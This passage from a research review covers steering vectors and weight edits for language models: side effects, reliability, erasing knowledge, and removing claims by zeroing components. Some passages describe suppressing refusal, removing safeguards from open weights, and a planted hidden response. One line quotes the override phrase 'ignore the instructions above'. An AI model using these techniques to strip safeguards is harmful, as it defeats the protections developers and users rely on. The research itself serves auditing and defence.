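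The edits that suppressed refusal were the most effective, and two of the methods closed more than half of the gap on Llama and Qwen. Edits that reduced social bias closed less than a fifth of it on any model, partly because the models already scored well. Edits aimed at other behaviours worsened social behaviours such as flattery the most, by up to 76%. Suppressing refusal lowered scores on commonsense moral questions by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination shifted the models' political answers by between 25% to the right and 28% to the left, depending on the model. Ong and colleagues, who measured 67 behaviours, also found that side effects are common. The side effects here affected behaviours that a developer would probably have wanted to protect.

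Reasoning changed by less than 2% in all of these tests, which seems to contradict the large losses of accuracy with Auto Steer. Differences in steering strength could explain part of this gap. Siu and colleagues discarded any setting that changed the model's next-token predictions on harmless instructions by a KL divergence of more than 0.1. Without that filter, steering was more effective against refusal and hallucination, but entanglement often more than doubled.

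They also tried replacing the filter with a gate like the one in CAST, which applies the edit only to prompts that resemble the target. For refusal, the gated edits were as effective as the unfiltered ones, and entanglement was near the filtered level. A gate depends on the model's ability to tell the relevant prompts from others. For bias, it worked poorly because the test prompts were too similar to the harmless prompts used to calibrate it, so it applied the edit when it should not have.

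Wu and colleagues note that a 2024 case study on social bias by Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic had already found that stronger steering harms a model's abilities.

### Reliability from one input to the next

Tuning can hide how fragile an edit is. AxBench selects the best strength for each concept, but a deployed edit has to work on requests it wasn't tuned for. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore fixes the layer and the vector, chooses one strength on a calibration set and keeps it for every later test. It then tests whether the edit controls the behaviour under normal conditions, whether the model keeps its abilities, and whether control holds up under stress. This is closer to how a company would use an edit, but Yang and colleagues point out that the benchmark examines only one strength per method and leaves out side effects on language quality and safety.

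Averages also hide failures. Suppose an edit raises the score for a behaviour by 1 point on 70 prompts and lowers it by 0.5 on the other 30. The average gain is 0.55, even though the edit has the opposite of the intended effect on 30% of the prompts. According to *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that spurious biases accounted for much of the effect on individual inputs, and that some concepts were "anti-steerable", meaning the steering vector produced the reverse of the intended effect. A spurious bias might be a preference for whichever answer comes first, which a vector can pick up from multiple-choice training data.

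The best method also depends on the task. *What Can We Actually Steer?* describes work by Brumley and colleagues (2024) in which one kind of vector was better at shifting a general behaviour and another was better at tasks that need a precise answer.

Reliability also depends on the training data, as Yang and colleagues note, citing Tan's study and later work by Braun and colleagues (2025). SteerScope refitted each method on 6 to 72 examples per concept and compared the results with those from the full 144. Difference-of-means steering kept a relatively large share of its effect with only a few examples, while A-PSR, ReFT-r1 and LoRA needed more. A team with a dozen examples may therefore be unable to use the most effective edits and would get only a weak effect from those it can use, whereas writing a prompt requires no examples.

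### Whether removed knowledge comes back

Developers who publish a model's weights may want to remove dangerous or private knowledge permanently, which requires editing the weights. But the knowledge can seem to be gone and then return after a little more training.

Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, attribute part of this to the look-up vectors for tokens, or embeddings, which most erasure methods leave untouched. If the vector for "Hogwarts" still resembles those for "wand" and "Harry", the model has a head start in relearning *Harry Potter*. Their method, EMBER, approximates each token's vector $e_t$ as a sum of features $z_i$ with coefficients $Y_{i,t}$, where each feature is shared by only a few tokens. It then subtracts the set $F$ of features related to the concept:

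$$e_t \leftarrow e_t - \delta\sum_{i\in F} Y_{i,t}\,z_i .$$

With $\delta = 1$, the edit removes exactly the concept's estimated contribution, and larger values of $\delta$ often worked better. The edit changes at most 174 tokens per concept, or 0.14% of the vocabulary.

Suslik and colleagues tested EMBER alone and in combination with methods that edit the MLP layers. RMU and CRISP retrain the model, RMU to push its representations of text about the concept being erased toward random vectors, and CRISP to suppress SAE features that respond to the concept. SNMF projects the concept's features out of the MLP weights directly. The table shows accuracy on four-option questions about 18 concepts, where guessing gives 25%. For the retraining test, they fine-tuned each edited model on a few paragraphs about the erased concept.

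| Method | Gemma-2-2B: after erasure | After retraining | Llama-3.1-8B: after erasure | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 73.3% | – | 84.4% | – |
| RMU | 43.4% | 56% | 22.8% | 70% |
| RMU with EMBER | 29.9% | 47% | 22.2% | 47% |
| CRISP | 32.9% | 55% | 36.9% | 76% |
| CRISP with EMBER | 29.2% | 42% | 26.9% | 52% |
| SNMF with EMBER | 37.7% | about 44% | 29.1% | 35% |

RMU reduced Llama's accuracy to chance, but a few paragraphs restored it to 70%. Adding EMBER barely changed the accuracy right after erasure but limited the recovery to 47%. A model's answers right after an edit are therefore a poor measure of how much knowledge can still be recovered. The best combination limited Llama's recovery to 35%, a large improvement but still above chance. On Gemma, the same combination left more knowledge in place right after erasure. If the paragraphs contain some of the answers,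 part of the regained accuracy is new learning, so the figures may overstate how much knowledge survived the erasure.

The choice of tokens didn't fully explain EMBER's effect, because other edits to the same vectors lowered accuracy less. Used alone on Llama, EMBER lowered accuracy to 45.8%, compared with 76.9% for adding random noise and 69.6% for replacing the vectors with the average vector.

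The side effects were mostly confined to words closely tied to the concept. After the *Harry Potter* edit, Gemma could still answer a question about Prince Harry. After Suslik and colleagues erased Valentine's Day from Llama, the model described the scent of a rose normally but fell into a loop when they asked for a romantic film. Adding EMBER to RMU or CRISP also made the models slightly better at answering open-ended questions about the erased concept, though they still did far worse than the unedited models. Because EMBER edits English tokens, the knowledge may remain accessible in other languages.

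### Removing a named claim from the weights

A single claim, such as a model's statement of who made it, should be easier to remove than knowledge of a subject, which is spread across many facts. In *From Latents to Wires*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) remove such claims by permanently setting model components to zero. An operator describes the claim in words, and the method finds the attention heads, MLP neurons or larger blocks that push the model toward the tokens expressing it. The method zeroes some of these components and prompts the model again. If the claim survives in another form, it uses the new answer to find the next components to zero. One Qwen model stopped calling itself Qwen but named its developer, Alibaba, until a second group of components was zeroed. Once the claim is gone, the method restores as many components as it can without bringing the claim back.

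Jin and colleagues used this method to remove claims about identity, knowledge cutoff and context length from Qwen3.5-4B and from GLM-4.7-Flash in two modes. All nine attempts succeeded on the test prompts. Removing Qwen's identity claims initially required closing 115 components, which lowered its score on an instruction-following benchmark from 82.1 to 74.7. Reopening 77 of them raised the score to 79.1. GLM wrongly claimed to be Claude under certain prompts, and closing four components stopped this while keeping benchmark scores within about a point of the original.

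The tests used only three held-out prompts for each claim, so a model that still made the claim on 30% of prompts would pass all three about a third of the time. Prompting also can't show what retraining would restore, and the RMU results are a reason to be careful about assuming that an edit has removed a claim just because the model no longer makes it.

Removing a behaviour does much more damage to a model's other abilities when training has spread that behaviour widely. Jin and colleagues planted a hidden response in Qwen and then removed it. When they planted it in one layer, disabling a single neuron was enough, with no loss of ability on their test prompts. When they planted it in three layers, the final edit disabled 148 components, and the instruction-following score fell from 79.5 to 64.5. Anyone who holds a model's weights can use the same method to remove a safeguard. The researchers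 suggest that developers could defend against this by spreading safety behaviours so widely during training that nobody can remove them without ruining the model.

Developers can also plan for removal during training. Methods such as GRAM, described in a July 2026 post by Anthropic and AE Studio, steer training so that a chosen capability ends up in a designated part of the model, and the developer knows in advance what to switch off. Jin and colleagues contrast their search with these methods.

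### Where edits are worth using

The benchmarks mostly test whether an edit can replace a prompt, but some uses of edits, such as fine adjustment, don't depend on the result. A prompt can request "slightly more formal" answers, but the size of the change depends on the model's response to that wording, whereas a steering vector's coefficient can be set to any value. Yang and colleagues consider this the main reason to keep using activation edits, because it allows stronger effects than the prompt baseline reaches.

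Edits can also take little compute. A difference-of-means vector requires no training and only one addition per token at the edited layer. Learned edits take more compute to fit, and A-PSR needs a trained edit for every layer. Difference-of-means vectors can also detect concepts without editing the model, and in AxBench they did so slightly better than a prompted language model. A company could use such a vector to detect a behaviour and then respond with an added instruction or a human review, which avoids the damage that steering causes.

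Edits might also be harder for users to override than prompts. A user can write "ignore the instructions above", but can't directly change a vector added inside the model. AxBench and SteerScope steer models on ordinary requests, so they don't test whether edits withstand deliberate attempts to override them better than prompts do.

Side effects matter less in an audit, because nobody has to use the edited model afterwards. Siu and colleagues suppressed refusal for a similar purpose, to measure how robust each model's safeguards were and what else depended on them. Suppressing refusal also made Llama-3.1-8B more biased and worse at moral questions, while these effects were negligible in Qwen-2.5-7B. A prompt can't easily reveal such a difference, since the safeguard being tested may block it. An auditor still has to check that the behaviour isn't an artefact of the edit. A control with random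 directions detects only general damage, so it is more convincing to find an ordinary prompt that brings out the same behaviour in the unedited model.
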